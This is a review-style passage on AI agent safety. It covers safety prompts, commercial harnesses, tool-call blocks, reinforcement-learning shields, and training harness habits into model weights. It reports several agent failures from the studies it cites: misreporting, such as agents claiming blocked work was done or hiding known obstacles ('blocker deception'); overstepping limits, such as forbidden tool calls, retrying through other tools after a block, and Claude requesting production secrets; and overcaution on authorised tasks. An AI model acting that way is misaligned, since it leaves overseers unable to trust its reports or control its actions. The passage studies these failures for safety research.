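Cartagena and Teixeira infer that Claude's safety comes largely from its training and much of GPT-5.2's from the prompt. When a neutral prompt replaces the safety-reinforced one, the share of runs with forbidden attempts rises from 5% to 20% for Claude and from 27% to 69% for GPT-5.2. Their inference holds in percentage points, where the increase is 15 for Claude and 42 for GPT-5.2. In relative terms, though, Claude's increase is larger, since its rate quadruples while GPT-5.2's grows to about two and a half times what it was. A developer who deletes the safety paragraph because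 she thinks her model is safe without it could still quadruple its violations.

Much of Claude's lead also comes from not using tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models did badly, with only 11% to 24% of runs free of forbidden attempts. That comparison is rather harsh on Claude because it excludes the runs without tool calls. In four of the six fields, any use of a data tool counted as forbidden, so making no call was often the correct response.

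DeepSeek's results show that avoiding tools can make a model look safer. It scored safest under the prompt that urged it to use tools, but its average number of calls fell from 3.4 to 1.8 per run under that prompt. Most of the improvement disappears when only runs with at least one call are counted. Cartagena and Teixeira can't explain why the number of calls fell.

They also compared what the models wrote with the tool calls they made. Even under the safety-reinforced prompt, the agent's last message refused the request in 219 runs where it had already made a forbidden call. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words and leaked no personal data in 266 runs, but it had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them. In some of these, the agent may have fetched the data and then decided not to pass it on. But it had already queried the database, and an evaluator who read only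 the last message would have counted the run as safe.

### Comparing whole harnesses

A commercial product contains much more than a paragraph of instructions. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) compared models on their own with the same models in complete harnesses. Each task has matched versions with the same tools and workflow, including one that looks risky but that the user has authorised, and one that looks routine but requires something the agent has no permission to do. This distinguishes agents that respect permissions from those that avoid anything that looks risky. Automatic judges scored each complete run, and human raters' scores were mostly within one point of theirs on a four-point scale.

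| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks handled correctly | Routine-looking unauthorised tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's harness | 45.6% | 94.3% |

Removing Codex from GPT-5.5 would change almost nothing on this test. The model already avoids nearly every unauthorised action, but it completes fewer than three in ten authorised tasks. With OpenClaw, a harness that pushes the agent to keep acting until the job is finished, the agent completes more of them and is just as safe.

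The harness matters more for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It cuts the rate of unsafe runs by about two thirds, from 16.4% to 5.7%, but also lowers completion of authorised work by 10 percentage points. The harness seems to have made the agent more cautious in general, including when caution wasn't needed.

The study also roughly indicates how much the weights contribute. Qwen3.8-27B handled 97.4% of the unauthorised tasks safely and completed 37.1% of the authorised ones. A version labelled "Uncensored" handled 66.4% of the unauthorised tasks safely and completed 90.2% of the authorised ones. The 31-point drop in safety is about three times the largest difference a harness made. This is a single pair of models, but it suggests that the weights matter more than the commercial harness on these tasks.

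A scaffold can also improve task completion and safety together. Yang and colleagues trained a small module that reads the run so far and revises the agent's reasoning just before it acts. Averaged over ten systems, the module raised completion of authorised tasks by 18.2 points and safety on unauthorised ones by 5.4 points, so removing it would lower both.

### What an agent attempts and what takes effect

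Unlike an instruction, a block takes effect only after the agent attempts an action. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this difference by running their scenarios with no monitoring, with silent monitoring, and with rules that refused forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. They counted a leak when the agent attempted a forbidden call and personal data then appeared in its final reply. Under the neutral prompt, the rules reduced leaks in every model, by 6 points (Claude) to 31 points (GLM).

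The rules did not detectably reduce forbidden attempts. The largest difference in any model was 4.5 points, and the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 to 13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that blocking stops bad actions without changing the model's behaviour.

Their measure could hardly have produced a different result, though. The model learned of the rules only when they blocked a call, and a single forbidden attempt made the whole run count as unsafe. Until that first block, runs with and without the rules were almost identical. Testing whether a model learns from being blocked would require counting its attempts after the first block. Cartagena and Teixeira have only preliminary observations on this. Some models gave up, others tried again through different tools, and in extreme cases a model told the user that it had completed work the rules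 had blocked. The experiments also didn't test whether blocks during training leave a lasting habit, since the models' weights never changed.

A model may also rely on a block that it only assumes is in place. In one run, a user asked Claude to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security policies. In its written reasoning, Claude identified this as an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to bypass any security. It then noted that the tools had their own access controls, decided to let those controls determine what was allowed, and requested four production secrets, including a database password. The rules blocked the requests in this run, but the same calls would have succeeded in an unmonitored run. An automatic classifier labelled 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs without blocking as cases of recognising a risk and acting anyway, but it relied on keywords and its error rate is unknown.

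The relation between attempts and effects is simple if an agent makes at most one forbidden attempt per run:

rate of effects = rate of attempts × share of attempts that get past the block

Suppose a block stops 95% of forbidden calls. With the neutral-prompt figures above, GPT-5.2 would complete a forbidden action in about 3.5% of runs (0.69 × 0.05) and Claude in 1% (0.20 × 0.05). The block would shrink the difference between the two agents from 49 points to 2.5. An agent that retries after being blocked would complete forbidden actions more often than this formula predicts.

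In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to measure both rates. In their simulated bank, the agent was not allowed to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a larger sum to get around the limit. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B under the same written rules without tools, with tools that let violations through, and with tools that blocked them.

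Without tools, Llama never advised breaking the rules, while Mistral did so in up to 18% of cases, depending on the kind of request. With tools, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of ordinary requests, and in 85% of those that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. Tools are the least that any harness provides, so part of the danger comes from even a minimal scaffold. But these results cover only two older open models on one kind of task, and newer models may well have lower rates.

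The study's comparison of attempted and completed violations is less convincing. On requests that required arithmetic first, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs with blocking and completed one in 41% of runs without it. Yu and colleagues take the gap to mean that enforcement suppressed half of the unsafe intentions. But nothing was blocked in the runs that produced the lower figure, so blocking can't explain it. Some transfers may have failed for other reasons, or Llama may have acted differently in the two conditions, though that would be strange because the prompts were the same and its choice of words wasn't random. Counting attempts and completed violations in the same runs would have avoided the problem.

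### Instructions for honest reports

A coding agent can also do harm by leaving problems out of its report. If it couldn't find a file that the tests need and doesn't say so, the developer may ship unchecked work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this kind of failure, which it calls "blocker deception". According to the card's overview, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

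OpenAI responded with a scaffold, adding instructions in Codex. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its November 2026 announcement of the models, reports that these instructions substantially reduce the omissions. Other companies' harnesses don't include them, so two products built on the same model could differ in how honestly they report failed work, and customers would have no easy way to notice.

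If a few instructions are enough to make a model mention a missing file, it must be able to notice the obstacle and describe it. Without the instructions, it lacks the tendency to do so. Training is therefore more likely to improve honest reporting than a behaviour the model can't produce even when told to.

### Removing a scaffold from an untrained model

All of these comparisons use the original model, with and without its scaffold, so they don't show how much of the scaffold's benefit training could preserve. They do measure the total benefit, which is the denominator of the retention ratio. For GPT-5.2 with the paragraph of safety instructions, the benefit is 42 points, enough to make a training experiment worthwhile. For DeepSeek V4 Pro with its harness, it is about 11 points. For GPT-5.5 with Codex, it is slightly below zero on the unauthorised tasks, so there is nothing to preserve.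 This may be because GPT-5.5's training already included similar work, or because Codex never contributed much to this kind of safety. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

If someone removes several layers at once, the effects should multiply. With both the safety paragraph and the imaginary block that stops 95% of forbidden calls, GPT-5.2 would complete a forbidden action in about 1.4% of runs (0.27 × 0.05). Removing the block raises the rate to 27%, and removing the paragraph as well raises it to 69%, roughly fifty times the starting rate. This assumes that the block catches the same share of attempts with or without the paragraph. The attempt rates come from hostile or improper requests, so ordinary office work would produce far fewer violations, but the effects would still multiply.

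Removing a scaffold does not always make an agent less safe. Taking away map-reduce would raise Opus 4.6's resistance to sycophancy and lower Llama 4's, and dropping an overzealous search for bias would make some models more accurate. The studies also began each run with the scaffold already present or absent. An agent that loses its instructions halfway through a long task, as Yue's did when the harness condensed the conversation, can still see its own earlier behaviour. None of these experiments tested whether such an agent would remain as careful as before.

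Before removing a block, a developer can use its log of refused calls to estimate how often the agent would have done damage without it, because the block hardly changes the agent's first attempt in a run. The effect of removing an instruction is harder to estimate because there is no record of the violations it prevented. The developer can count them only by running the agent without the instruction somewhere harmless.

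## What happens when a shield used in training is switched off?

The blocks described so far surrounded models whose weights stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning researchers have trained agents behind such blocks, or shields, and then switched the shields off. Some agents did worse than agents that had never had a shield. Others, which kept learning while the shield was gradually removed, were almost as safe without it. All of them were small programs that learned a single game or control task from scratch, not language models. Their safety failures were events such as collisions and broken speed limits.

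### How a shield chooses what to block

A shield needs a model of whatever matters for safety, including what each action can lead to and how likely each result is. It uses this model to calculate the risk of each action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the probability of reaching each one, and m(s′) is the chance of an accident from there if the agent then plays as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold.

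Suppose a left turn leads to a harmless corridor 90% of the time and otherwise to one where even the safest choices end in a collision 30% of the time. The turn's risk is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 blocks it and one with a threshold of 0.05 allows it. If every action is over the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one.

Some shields remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, and others replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. When the action is a continuous quantity, such as rotor thrust, the shield can move it to a nearby safe value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts all of these as shields, though engineers often call the last kind a safety filter.

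Shields make training safer and often faster. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. But a reinforcement learning agent judges an action by what happens after taking it. If the shield blocks every dangerous action, the agent never sees the bad results and may rate those actions as highly as safe ones.

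### Snake with and without the shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, or by cutting the other snake off so that it crashes. At each crossing, the shield estimated the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocked the corridors that were too dangerous.

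The agents' rewards encouraged them to cut off their opponent, which meant taking risks. One agent trained without a shield and another with a shield that blocked any action with a risk above 1%. Two more trained with what Könighofer and colleagues call an informed shield, which also penalised the agent 100 points for each blocked action, the same penalty as for losing the game. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

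| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the agents perform almost identically. When it is switched off, the agent that trained without a shield wins 43 fewer times, and the agent that trained with the ordinary shield wins 208 fewer times. Testing the agents only with the shield on would not have revealed this difference.

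Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, since a snake can also lose by reaching the apples too slowly. But Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions with the shield off at intervals during training, and the agent trained without a shield had the fewest. The table gives one finished agent per row, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

### Why penalties helped only partly

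The informed shields recovered some of the lost wins, but both agents fell well short of 870. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early, which makes it harder for the agent to connect the penalty with the danger. An unshielded agent loses points when it crashes, whereas an informed shield deducts points for a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later.

The penalty was also the same for every blocked action. With a 1% threshold, the agent was penalised as much for trying to enter a corridor with a 2% risk as for trying to enter one that led to a certain crash. Because the shield kept the agent out of dangerous positions, the agent had little practice at escaping them. Once it made a mistake without the shield, it may have faced positions it had never seen in training.

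Penalties can work better if they reflect how unsafe the proposed action was. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with a filter that corrected unsafe commands. The penalty grew with the square of the correction, multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 1, the drone scored 214 out of 250 for following its path with the filter on, and 31 with it off. With a weight of 10, it averaged 211 either way, although the unfiltered scores varied much more. A developer who picked the weight by filtered performance would choose 1 and get a drone that could barely follow its path without the filter.

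All the agents broke the safety limits once the filter was off, including the drone that kept its score, though they did so less often after training with larger penalties. A drone could score well while breaking the limits because parts of the figure of eight lay outside the permitted area.

Chance also affects whether an agent becomes dependent on its shield. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using ten random seeds (starting points for the random numbers in training) for each setup. In one set of two-dimensional docking tests, agents trained with a shield succeeded 92% of the time with it and 34% without it. When training included a small penalty each time the shield intervened, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, the penalised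 agents did as well without the shield as with it, and no agent in the corresponding pendulum tests became dependent. In the setups where dependence appeared, some seeds produced dependent agents and others didn't. One agent coping without its shield therefore doesn't show that its training method is safe.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) aimed to train agents that would not need their filter after training. They tested the method in simulation on an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

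| Training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor extra penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

As in Snake, the agent trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than an agent trained without one. Adding the penalty prevented most of the loss, and the penalty alone worked almost as well. The penalty grew with the difference between the agent's proposed action and the one the filter would have chosen, so training with the penalty alone still used the filter's calculations but didn't block any actions.

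Blocking prevented collisions during training. It also seems to have helped when the agent's movements were randomly disturbed. In that setting, training with both the filter and the penalty gave 91.7% success once the filter was removed, compared with 87.6% for training with the penalty alone. Even so, removing the filter from the best agent in the table raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Yang, Werner and colleagues also had a humanoid robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter, but they give no failure rate for these demonstrations.

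### Fading the shield while the agent learns

Another option is to remove the shield before training ends. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tried this in six small grid worlds where the agent lacked some of the information it needed. In one, a rover with unreliable position and battery readings had to cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy.

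Some agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes (complete attempts at the task) and then lost it all at once. Others lost it gradually after the first 1,000 episodes, as the probability p that the shield would operate fell from 1 to 0. When p is 0.9, about one forbidden action in ten gets through, and the agent receives the negative reward that follows. As p falls, the agent has to rely increasingly on what it has learned. Both groups kept learning until they had completed 5,000 episodes.

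The table shows the number of safety violations, averaged over the six worlds. Each count covers 5,000 episodes, and each episode can have at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield never removed | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

After training, agents that had never had a shield broke the rules in about 20% of episodes. The rate was 10% for agents whose shield was switched off suddenly and 0.1% for those whose shield was switched off gradually.

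Suddenly switching off the shield still led to many violations at first. The shield prevented every violation while it was on, so all 1,867 must have come after the switch-off, in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. The agents had come to depend on the shield, then partly recovered through further training.

It is less clear why the gradual method worked so well. Twenty-seven violations gave the agent very little experience of danger, though the shield was still blocking some actions for part of that time. Perhaps each failure had a strong effect because it stood out among mostly successful runs, whereas an agent that suddenly lost its shield failed so often that it also unlearned what had been working. Carr and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

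These results look better than the Snake results mainly because the grid-world agents kept learning after the shield began to disappear. Könighofer and colleagues ran their trained Snake agents unshielded, with no chance to adapt. Their 698 wins therefore measure how much an agent depends on its shield at the moment of removal, whereas the 502 grid-world violations reflect the dependence that remains after thousands more episodes.

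The tasks also differed in how well an agent could learn them unaided. Agents learned to play Snake well through ordinary training, so a shield could improve their play only a little. In the grid worlds, rewards were rare and unshielded agents often failed before finding any. In a maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while the same agent with a shield reached the goal after about 47. Agents that trained with a shield therefore had many more successes to learn from, which may be why they were safer than agents that had never had one, even when the shield was switched off suddenly. A Snake agent might also recover if it kept training while its shield was phased out, but Könighofer and colleagues did not try this.

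### The case for keeping the filter

Many researchers prefer to leave the shield on. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that agents trained with a shield also need it in deployment, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that removing the filter gives up its safety guarantee and may reduce performance. Recent methods often treat the filter as a permanent part of the system. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy that takes over whenever the shield overrides the agent, in training and deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter throughout, so that robots learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides.

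Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a permanent filter need not prevent an agent from performing at its best. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every action that could make a later accident unavoidable and leaves all other actions alone.

A perfect filter leaves an already safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy gets the same reward with or without the filter. The filter also lets only safe actions take effect, so no filtered agent can do better than that policy. The highest reward achievable with the filter is therefore the same as the highest a safe policy can achieve without it. In simulated driving tasks, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training with their stricter filter, and the agents performed at least as well as those trained without one.

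The theorem guarantees nothing once the filter is gone, and the reasoning behind it helps explain why agents come to depend on the filter. Two agents might behave identically except at the edge of a cliff, where one proposes to stop and the other proposes to drive off. If the filter replaces the second proposal with a stop, both agents earn the same reward, so training does not favour the careful one unless the reward includes a penalty for being overridden.

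Real shields also block some actions that would have been fine. In Snake, the 1% shield sometimes kept the agent away from apples because of a slight risk, which gave its opponent time to win. Carr and colleagues found that when episodes were very short, an unshielded rover could outperform a shielded one by taking the chance that its fuel would last. This excessive caution is one reason they give for removing a shield after training, at least where an occasional violation is unfortunate but not critical.

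### From Snake to language models

The problem with rewards applies to language models too. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train her disk-cleaning agent with a hook that blocks unapproved deletions, and she bases the reward only on the final state of the disk. A run in which the agent tries to delete the photographs and is blocked can receive the same reward as one in which it asks first. She could subtract points for blocked calls, with larger penalties for more serious attempts. She could also train the agent on disposable copies of a disk and gradually remove the hook, so that some bad deletions succeed and lower the reward. Other researchers have tried gradually removing written skills from a language model's prompt in a similar way.

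The effect probably won't be the same size in language models. A Snake agent learns about collisions only by having them, so a shield can remove its only source of information. A language model has read about lost files and backups, and has usually had some safety training before anyone adds a hook. The greater danger may be that rewards for finishing quickly reduce the caution the model already had. The experiments with small agents can't measure this because those agents started with no caution.

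A language model can also read the message that a refused call returns. If the message explains the danger, it could help the model avoid similar actions later. But it might also lead the model to look for another route, as some models did when Cartagena and Teixeira's rules blocked their calls.

The case for permanent filtering is weaker for language-model agents because nobody can build them a perfect filter. The grid worlds had at most 5,976 states, and Carr and colleagues could compute each shield in under three minutes. A laptop has far too many possible states to list, and whether a deletion is safe depends on what the laptop's owner wants to keep. Any practical filter will miss some harmful actions, so the agent's own habits matter even if the filter stays on permanently. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful deletions, and training with the filter on raises the share of runs in which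 the agent attempts one from 2% to 10%. If the agent makes at most one attempt per run, the share of runs in which a harmful deletion succeeds rises from 0.2% to 1%, even with the filter still on.

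## Can the habits a harness produces be trained into the weights?

In 2026 several groups tried to train language models to keep the benefits of a specialised harness after it was removed. Harness-Zero, the most complete attempt, trained a small model and then removed the harness. On average, the trained model did about as well without the harness as it had done with it before training. The tasks involved spreadsheets, simulated apps and chemistry, so this is evidence about skill, although some of the habits the model learned resemble safety checks.

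### Why copying recorded runs can fail

The obvious method is to record an agent working in its scaffold and fine-tune a model on the recordings. This can work well if the fine-tuned model keeps the same tools. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) describes small models that learned to search for documents and execute code by imitating a larger model's runs. A model with 0.5 billion parameters trained this way matched a model three times its size trained only on written reasoning.

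The method is less suitable when the harness will be removed, because the recordings contain many calls to tools that the student won't have. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student on runs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made with specialised chemistry tools. In a minimal harness, the student kept trying to call the missing tools, often until it ran out of turns. It solved 3% of the test problems, down from 12% before training. Some teachers also call tools that their own harness lacks. *Orchard* (2026) describes training coding agents on about 107,000 recorded runs and reports discarding runs with such calls.

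A student model that copies a stronger model gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, even when every tool remains available. Ye and colleagues trained students on runs that GPT-5.6 Sol had made in the minimal harness. These students then repeated the same command at least five times in 13% of spreadsheet runs and 21% of app runs.

Plain imitation may also miss the reasoning behind an action. A disk-cleaning agent might copy a deletion but not the decision to look for a backup first. In *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that a student model trained to match every token in the same way can copy what the teacher does and skip the planning behind it, so they train reasoning and actions with separate objectives.

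### Turning the harness into a reviewer

Harness-Zero starts by building a specialised harness for each kind of task. Ye and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in a minimal harness. Other AI agents examined its failures and added tools, instructions, notes on common mistakes, and middleware (code that intervenes at fixed points in a run). The agents did this for three rounds, each time working on the tasks the model still failed. Each addition had to help with a whole class of tasks and could not include the answer to a particular one.

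The next step converts the harness into private guidance for a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each tool becomes a recipe for doing the same job with ordinary commands. Each automatic block becomes an alert about what to look for, and the instructions given to the student become criteria for judging its work.

The student then attempts the training tasks in the minimal harness, and the reviewer reads each response before it takes effect. At turn t, the student proposes a response y_t. The reviewer makes a decision d_t and, if necessary, writes a replacement z_t. The accepted response ỹ_t is

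ỹ_t = y_t if d_t = PASS

ỹ_t = z_t if d_t = REPLACE

The minimal harness h executes the accepted response and adds the result to what the student can see:

c_{t+1} = T_h(c_t, ỹ_t)

Here c_t is the student's context at turn t, and T_h is the operation of executing a response and recording its result.

The reviewer is instructed to let through sound proposals and mistakes that the student is likely to notice and repair on its own. Otherwise, it should make the smallest coherent correction and hand control back. It can read the guidance and the student's visible record, but not the student's files or the correct answer. It may replace at most five responses in a run, though some runs had a limit of three or one.

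Ye and colleagues first tested the reviewer without training anything. Averaged over two leading models and three kinds of task, the success rate was 68.6% in the minimal harness, 78.1% in the specialised one and 81.1% with the reviewer. A reviewer without guidance reached 69.2%. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from the guidance, and the conversion had preserved it.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses:

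θ̂ = argmin_θ − Σ_τ Σ_t log π_θ^h(ỹ_t | c_t)

The sums run over the recorded runs τ and the turns t in each run. π_θ^h(ỹ_t | c_t) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the accepted response in the minimal harness. Minimising the expression makes the accepted responses more probable, whether the student or the reviewer wrote them. Training leaves out the student's rejected proposals and the reviewer's notes, and the trained student works in the minimal harness alone.

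### From a blocked action to a habit

One of the blocks in the spreadsheet harness protects cells that already contain values. In many tasks, the agent must fill a range in which a few cells hold worked examples. It should infer the rule from these examples and leave them unchanged. When the agent tries to finish, the block compares the workbook with the original and prevents the agent from finishing if an example has changed.

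Suppose the range runs from B3 to B40, and B3 and B4 contain examples. The student writes a script that fills all 38 cells, overwriting both examples, and proposes to finish. The reviewer can't open the workbook, but it gets an alert that the visible record contains no comparison of the old and new files. It replaces the student's final message with a command that writes and runs a short comparison script, which prints "FAIL" and the addresses of the changed cells. The student reads this on its next turn, restores the examples and works out the rule again.

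Fine-tuning on this run makes the student more likely to run the comparison at the point where it was about to stop. A shield that only refused the premature finish would protect the workbook but would not give the student an example of the check. Ye and colleagues deliberately prevent the reviewer from running the comparison in private, because the student could not learn a check that never appeared in its record. A developer could convert a hook on her disk-cleaning agent in the same way, so that the training run would contain a command that looks for the backup instead of a refused deletion.

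### How much survived

The table gives success rates in per cent. Retrosynthesis means working out which starting chemicals could produce a given molecule.

| Task | Original model, minimal harness | Original model, specialised harness | Trained model, minimal harness | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 1.63 |
| Simulated apps | 26.8 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 1.50 |
| Retrosynthesis | 12.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 0.69 |
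| Average | 23.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 | 1.14 |

Overall retention is (44.3 − 23.3) / (41.7 − 23.3), or about 1.14. For retrosynthesis it is (30 − 12) / (38 − 12), or about 0.69. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to what each harness supplies. The spreadsheet and app harnesses mostly encode routines for inspecting data, making a limited change and verifying it, which a training run can demonstrate. The chemistry harness also contains knowledge about reactions, a program that generates candidate answers and one that tests them. Without this harness, the model has to supply the chemistry from its weights and write the programs itself.

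The test sets were small, with 100 spreadsheet tasks, 56 groups of app tasks and 100 chemistry problems, and each figure in the table comes from a single trained model. If we treat the results as independent, the trained model's average lead over the specialised harness is 2.6 points, with a 95% margin of about 9 points. The two may well be equally good, and even the shortfall in retrosynthesis could be chance. The 21-point gain over the original model in the minimal harness is much less likely to be chance, with a margin of about 8 points. When Ye and colleagues repeated the spreadsheet training with two other random seeds, the models scored 43% and 49%.

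Retention can exceed 1 even when the gain didn't come from the harness. As a control, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the student on its own successful runs, without a reviewer or guidance but with twice as many attempts to choose from. This raised success on the app tasks from 26.8% to 50.0%, slightly more than the specialised harness had achieved, so the formula would give a retention of 1.08 for a model trained without the harness. Harness-Zero beat this control by 8.9 points on apps, 13 on spreadsheets and 16 on retrosynthesis, and these differences are a better estimate of what the harness contributed.

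A single model trained on all three sets of runs averaged 35.8%, a retention of about 0.68. It did slightly better than the specialist on spreadsheets but much worse on the other tasks. A developer who wants one model to learn the habits of many harnesses should therefore expect to lose some of the benefit, at least with this amount of training data.

The trained model also used fewer tokens without the harness. On spreadsheets, it read 222,100 tokens per task, compared with 516,000 for the original model in the specialised harness. On retrosynthesis, it read 15,400, compared with 118,100. Total token use, including output, fell by between 27% on apps and 86% on retrosynthesis. The reviewer made chemistry runs take about 2.4 times as long, but only during the collection of training data.

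### Which runs are worth learning from

Ye and colleagues also trained the same student on retrosynthesis runs from other sources. The middle column shows how often the recorded runs succeeded, and the last column shows how the student did in the minimal harness after training.

| Source of the training runs | Success while recording | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 12% |
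| GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal harness | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the specialised harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| Student in the specialised harness | 39.4% | 12% |
| Student with a reviewer that had no guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Student with a reviewer that knew the answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| Student with a reviewer that had the harness's guidance | 59.4% | 30% |

Successful runs were not always good training data. The reviewer that knew the answers guided the student to success almost every time, yet the trained student solved only 15% of new problems. Ye and colleagues suspect that this reviewer encouraged shortcuts that don't generalise. Something similar could happen in safety training. If an overseer told an agent which folders were safe to delete, the agent would complete its runs without mistakes but learn little about how to find out for itself.

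It is less clear why the guided reviewer did so much better than the stronger model working alone. Ye and colleagues point out that the student starts from its own situations and receives corrections it can carry out. But in the retrosynthesis runs, the reviewer replaced 88% of the turns and wrote 94% of the tokens, so very little of the student's own behaviour was left. Perhaps the guidance mattered more than the review. They could have tested this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the converted guidance and letting it solve the problems alone in the minimal harness, but they didn't include that condition. On the app tasks, the reviewer replaced only 15% of the turns and the gain over the original model was the largest of the three, so the argument for learning from the student's own situations is more convincing there.

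### The 28 recovered habits

A higher success rate doesn't show which habits a model has learned, so Ye and colleagues wrote programs to detect the behaviours that the specialised harnesses encouraged. For each behaviour, they selected the test tasks where the original model showed it in the specialised harness but not in the minimal one. They kept the 28 behaviours with at least ten such tasks. On average, the trained model showed each behaviour on 82.3% of the tasks selected for it.

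Several of these behaviours resemble safety checks:

| Behaviour | Tasks where the trained model showed it |
|---|---|
| Inspects the workbook before editing | 32 of 32 |
| Reopens the saved workbook to verify it | 17 of 17 |
| Protects cells that were already filled | 24 of 26 (92%) |
| Scans the answer range after saving | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Avoids repeating a failed call | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Reads back changes made in an app | 6 of 12 (50%) |

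The original model scores zero on every behaviour because Ye and colleagues selected the tasks on which it had failed to show that behaviour. This makes the recovery rates hard to interpret. Suppose the original model reads back its changes in a random half of its runs. Its one recorded run on a task will often lack the check, and the task may then enter the comparison with a baseline of zero. If the model tried the same task again, it would read back its changes about half the time without any training, so a rate of 6 in 12 would not be evidence of learning.

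A second run of the original model in the minimal harness would have provided the missing baseline. The appendix describes the detectors and task selection but includes no such run. Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement in some behaviours. The original model failed to inspect the workbook first in at least 32 of 100 spreadsheet tasks, so its normal rate was probably well below the trained model's 32 out of 32. Chance is harder to rule out for protecting filled cells, because nobody has reported how many of the tasks contained filled cells or how often the original model left them alone.

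In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) do report base rates for similar habits. They trained Qwen3.5 models with reinforcement learning in an ordinary harness. Whenever every attempt at a task failed, the same model tried again in several specialised harnesses, and training used those runs in place of the failures. The figures below come from tests in the ordinary harness and give the percentage of runs in which another model detected the behaviour.

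| Behaviour | Original model | Plain reinforcement learning | Harness-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up how a function works before first using it | 22.9 | 38.2 | 67.6 |
| Reads back the result after its last change | 69.2 | 56.9 | 69.4 |
| Writes its own checks when the usual tests are blocked | 15.4 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Inspects its changes after the last edit to code | 16.3 | 23.5 | 27.5 |

The original model already read back its last change in 69.2% of runs on simulated apps. The rate for Harness-Zero's original model may differ, since the harness and detection method were different, but it was probably not close to zero.

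Plain reinforcement learning made the agent less likely to perform this check, even as it became better at the tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate on apps rose from 31.9% to 49.0%. One plausible explanation, from *MiMo-V2.6*, is that models may ignore a harness's requirements during reinforcement learning if the reward doesn't measure them. Harness-S raised the success rate further, to 56.9%, and kept the read-back habit at its original level. A developer who trains for task success should therefore measure how often her agent performs its checks, including existing ones, before and after training.

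### Habits that depend on missing information

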